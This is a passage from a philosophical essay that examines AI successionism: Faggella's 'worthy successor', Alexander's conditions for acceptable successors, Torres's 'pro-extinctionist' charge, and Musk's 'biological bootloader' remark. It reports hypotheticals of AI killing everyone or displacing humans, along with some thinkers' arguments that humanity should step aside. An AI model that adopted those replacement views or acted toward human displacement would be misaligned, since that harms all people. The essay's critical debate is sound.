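This sounds much more like attachment than impartial value. Sutton speaks of *our* understanding, as if he wants machines to continue something people began. A mathematician who felt the same way would have what Scheffler calls a reason of valuation. But intelligence and consciousness are not ours in the way our mathematics is, since an alien could have both without any connection to us. If Sutton wants the light of humanity to go on, he should ask that the machines learn from humans and care about some of what they learned. An AI that understood physics perfectly but had no interest in who discovered it, or in anything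 else we cared about, might not meet this condition.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, finds consolation in the grandeur he sees in realising that one is a tiny part of a scheme that leads the universe towards greater complexity. Many people want to belong to something larger than themselves, but usually to something they already value, such as a science or a religion. They may not value greater complexity in itself, since Soares's puppet shows, which never repeat a line and have no audience, would also make the universe more complex.

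### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella hopes for what he calls a "worthy successor". David Shapiro, who used to believe in replacement himself, summarises Faggella's view in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). Faggella talks about "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. According to Shapiro's summary, Faggella thinks morality requires us to create beings greater than ourselves and then "step aside".

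Some successors would presumably not be "worthy," so Faggella has a reason to wait for one that is. The appeal to inevitability provides no such reason. "Step aside" is harder to interpret, because humans could in principle give up power and go on living, just as a manager can step aside for a younger colleague without dying.

Faggella's duty resembles Shiller's proposal that we make way for machines with better lives, but a superior species might not be happier. If the machines had more potentia but were miserable, Shiller would see no reason to make way for them. Faggella would have to explain why potentia matters more than how well anyone lives.

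| Proponent | What must the successor have? | Do humans live on beside it? | What is the main appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page, as others report him | A digital mind | Not necessarily | Impartial value and the course of evolution |
| Verdon | Consciousness | Not necessarily, though other accelerationists say yes | Impartial value and our limits in space |
| Sutton | Understanding, intelligence and perhaps consciousness | Not necessarily | Inevitability, and continuing something of ours |
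| Moravec | The ability to design and build its own kind | No | Inevitability and parenthood |
| Faggella, as Shapiro reports him | Superiority to us | Humans step aside | A moral duty |

None of the five asks for a successor that would carry on particular human practices. Sutton comes closest, but he mentions only very general things.

### Alexander on acceptable successors

Alexander is more demanding. On Astral Codex Ten, he contrasts an optimistic story with a pessimistic one. In the optimistic story, AIs and humans live together peacefully, and some merge. The AIs and cyborgs then settle the galaxy, create art and philosophy too advanced for us to follow, and remember their human forebears fondly. Humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In the pessimistic story, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects something in between, and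 asks which features would determine whether the outcome is good.

He puts consciousness first, because losing it forever might mean losing everything of value. It may arise in any sufficiently intelligent system, or only in a few kinds. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them.

He would also be more willing to accept successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. A system like GPT has millions of copies, but a society of them might be more like a hive mind than a nation. This matters to someone with Scheffler's attachments because friendship and argument require more than one person.

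His remaining requirement is an interest in art, science, philosophy and other things people pursue out of curiosity. Any machine with a goal will find some physics useful, but not necessarily music. If humans make art mostly to impress one another, machines that are not individuals in our sense might not make any.

Even if the machines had all these traits, Alexander would still feel some resistance. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own, but he bets that even Page would want us to defeat them. He also thinks it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. His explanation is that everyone has basic rights to life, liberty and property, so he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs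 that did not want to replace us by force.

The comparison supports more than Alexander takes from it. Suppose the colonists had harmed nobody, but every Native American child had freely chosen to speak English and forget the old stories. An elder who regretted this would do so out of attachment to his people's way of life, not out of racism or a belief that anyone had violated his rights. Someone could regret a peaceful replacement of humanity for the same reason, although she would have no right to force the children to stay.

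Alexander concludes that successors we could be proud of will not appear by default, and that making them takes the same work as being able to trust them with decisions about humanity's fate. This seems right, and it gives proponents of succession a reason to be cautious that follows from their own goals. For example, if Verdon wants to preserve consciousness, he should want to know which machines are conscious.

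### Torres and the charge of pro-extinctionism

Torres calls Page, Verdon, Sutton and Moravec "pro-extinctionists". Most other pro-extinctionists want our extinction to be voluntary, but Torres argues in Truthdig that the accelerationists' view is compatible with a violent takeover.

The charge applies to Moravec, who wrote approvingly of "the end", and to Page if Musk's testimony is accurate. It does not apply to Tan unless he was insincere.

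Torres also applies it to many people who reject AI successionism. Torres distinguishes successors that are extensions of us, such as uploads, from AIs built from scratch that displace us "like an invasive species". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to prefer the first kind. Torres thinks both kinds would end our species, and that the word "successionism" hides this by drawing attention only to the second.

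Uploads could keep human memories, so anyone with attachments to the future has reason to distinguish them from purely artificial successors. But successors that continue human minds may not be available. Alexander doubts that humans will merge with AI by default. He points out that for about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. A merged being might likewise fall behind a pure machine.

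Torres accepts that someone could want to create posthumans without wanting them to replace us, and calls this the "coexistence view". But Torres finds it totally implausible that posthumans would keep us around, because we would be useless to them and use up resources.

Torres's warning is serious, but it assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them. People look after elderly parents and medieval churches that bring in no money, and posthumans who valued us might do the same, though nobody knows whether they would. Even if Torres is right about what would happen, the coexistence view is not a form of pro-extinctionism, because people can risk an outcome without favouring it.

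Torres groups these views under the acronym "TESCREAL", which covers transhumanism and several related beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. We can learn more about each person's view of successors by asking which beings they hope will exist and whether humans would be among them.

Coexistence might also disappoint people who love humanity, even if everyone survived. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) describes the plan called "AI 2040" as ending with people willingly giving all power to "virtuous" AIs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A benevolent AI could help people achieve their goals and still leave them unable to set any that affected the course of history. Humanity as Scheffler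 describes it keeps inventing new ways of living. If AIs did all the inventing, that humanity would in one respect have ended, even if every human was comfortable.

### Musk and Altman answer

Musk's own position has become less clear. In August 2014, he wrote that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader", according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. On 5 October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

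Torres reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI read the post similarly. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, had already concluded that Musk did not seem very concerned about whether humans survived, as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that Musk continued to highlight the risks of AI. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) covers a 1 December podcast on which Musk said he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both thrive.

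These statements are consistent, if only because the metaphor is vague. A bootloader gives up control but normally stays on the disk. More worryingly, the metaphor implies that humanity, like a bootloader, matters only because of what it starts. Someone who loved humanity would not describe its success this way, just as a mother would not call her son a success merely because his company outlived him.

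On 1 May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with a 2017 blog post in which he said we would be the first species to design our own descendants. He wrote that we could either serve as a bootloader for the machines and then fade away, or work out how to merge with them. He may have changed his mind, or he may see merging as a way for people to avoid replacement. If the latter, he and Torres disagree about whether a merged being would still be one of us.

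### How common are these views?

A handful of quotations can't establish how many people share these views. An academic paper that Torres quotes calls the sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading AI researchers. Shapiro describes the proponents as a small but growing group. Torres claims, as rhetoric rather than measurement, that nearly all of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want machines to take over.

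Surveys about extinction don't show what people think of AI successors. In one that Truthdig cites, 55 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat worried that advanced AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Some of them might have been less worried about conscious machines that shared our culture, and some of the others might have been calm only because they thought AI would never become so powerful. We also don't know whether the few participants who called extinction good in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues were thinking of successors.

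A better survey would describe the successors and vary one feature at a time. Participants could compare an empty Earth with one inhabited by conscious machines that know our history, and then compare those machines with later human generations. The researchers would also have to say whether anyone was killed, because otherwise the answers would mostly reflect objections to murder.

*Why They Disagree* (2026), first released in December 2025, provides better evidence about what experts disagree over. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that 82 per cent of the pairs were contradictory. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

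| Subject of the root disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether people can keep advanced AI under control.

Values may still matter substantially in this debate, because the study compared people who expect a catastrophe with people who do not, and a successionist disagrees with both groups about what would count as a catastrophe. LeCun and Page, for example, could both feel relaxed about AI for opposite reasons. Podcast guests may also leave their values unstated, although Koçak and colleagues tried to recover unstated premises and found that 42.5 per cent of the evaluative premises were implicit.

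They warn that disagreements about forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity. Slogans such as "Team Human" might encourage this. Two people who both love humanity can disagree about how dangerous AI is without either of them siding against humanity.

### Are the machines our children?

Moravec called the machines that would replace us "the children of our minds". The phrase is attractive because most parents hope their children will outlive them and accept that the children will differ from them. If the machines are our children, perhaps we should feel the same way about them.

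But calling something a child does not make anyone love it. A mother usually loves her son because he is hers and she has looked after him, and the word "son" describes that existing relationship. Nobody can yet have such a relationship with machines that have not been built, so when Moravec calls them children, he assumes an attachment that his readers may not have.

Calling someone family can sometimes help create an attachment. A couple who adopt a girl and call her their daughter are making a commitment, and love may follow as they keep it. The makers of an AI could commit themselves to it in a similar way, as Danaher's artificial offspring might require. But they cannot make that commitment for everyone else, just as the couple cannot make it for their neighbours. Calling AIs "our children" includes billions of people in a family they did not choose to start, and writing something an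 AI learned from, such as a recipe, hardly makes someone its parent.

An attachment to a particular machine would be more real. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a LessWrong post, imagines that people may one day admire their own instance of a future AI for its compassion and intelligence, and want such AIs to succeed us. Their attachment would give them reasons to protect the AI they knew, but not to replace their human neighbours with copies of it, just as a man's love for his wife gives him no reason to want everyone else to be like her.

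Even if the machines were our children, that would not mean we should make way for them. Parents make sacrifices for their children, but they do not owe them their own home while they still live in it. An heir has no right to hasten the death of the person they will inherit from. Machines that replaced us would also differ from ordinary children in ending humanity rather than continuing it.

The comparison is also awkward for successionists because, according to Samuel, they object to aligning AI with human values, whereas good parents try to pass on their values, though they accept that they may fail. Musk made this point at the trial. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports him saying that nobody can really control a very smart child once it grows up, but that one can try to instil honesty, integrity and care for humanity. His version of the comparison supports building AI carefully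 but doesn't support succession.

Alexander reverses the comparison, so that humanity is the child and building superintelligence is part of growing up. In an open letter that Torres quotes, he says that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres takes this as further evidence that Alexander is a pro-extinctionist, but the sentence is compatible with humans surviving. Someone attached to humanity might share the hope that it will grow up, and want to be sure that it would survive the process.

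### Talking to someone who does not love humanity

A proponent of succession might accept everything Scheffler says about attachment and reply, without any mistake in logic, that she is not attached to humanity. Describing other people's love for humanity will not give her a reason of love, just as it does not answer Greaves's question about why anyone should love humanity.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that some people who build AI hold such views because they face a painful tension between their work and the danger it may pose. This tension makes it attractive to believe that they are heroes on the right side of history and that the future will be good. This explanation may be true of some of them, but it does not show that their views are wrong.

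In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again*, Samuel describes people who think the world would be better off without us because we change the climate and drive other species extinct. Some of them may simply dislike humans. But people are rarely ashamed of strangers, and those who are ashamed of what humanity has done are emotionally vulnerable to how it behaves. That vulnerability is part of valuing humanity, so they may be disappointed in it but still attached to it.

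Someone who loves physics, as Verdon presumably does, but is indifferent to humanity should at least keep human physicists until she is sure that their machine successors are curious about physics. After that, her love of physics would be satisfied without humans.

Even someone who does not love humanity can see that destroying it would wrong the people who do. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, told Jacobin that Page and Sutton want to play "dice with humanity's future", and that he thinks this should be a crime.

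A proponent of AI succession may answer that people who love humanity are equally preventing something she values. But if people decline to build her successors, she loses a future she hoped for and nobody loses a being they already know, whereas those who love humanity would lose something that exists and that nobody can restore if it ended. This difference would not settle what to do if conscious machines already existed and she had come to love them. She could then ask people to protect those machines, which they could do without giving them the Earth.
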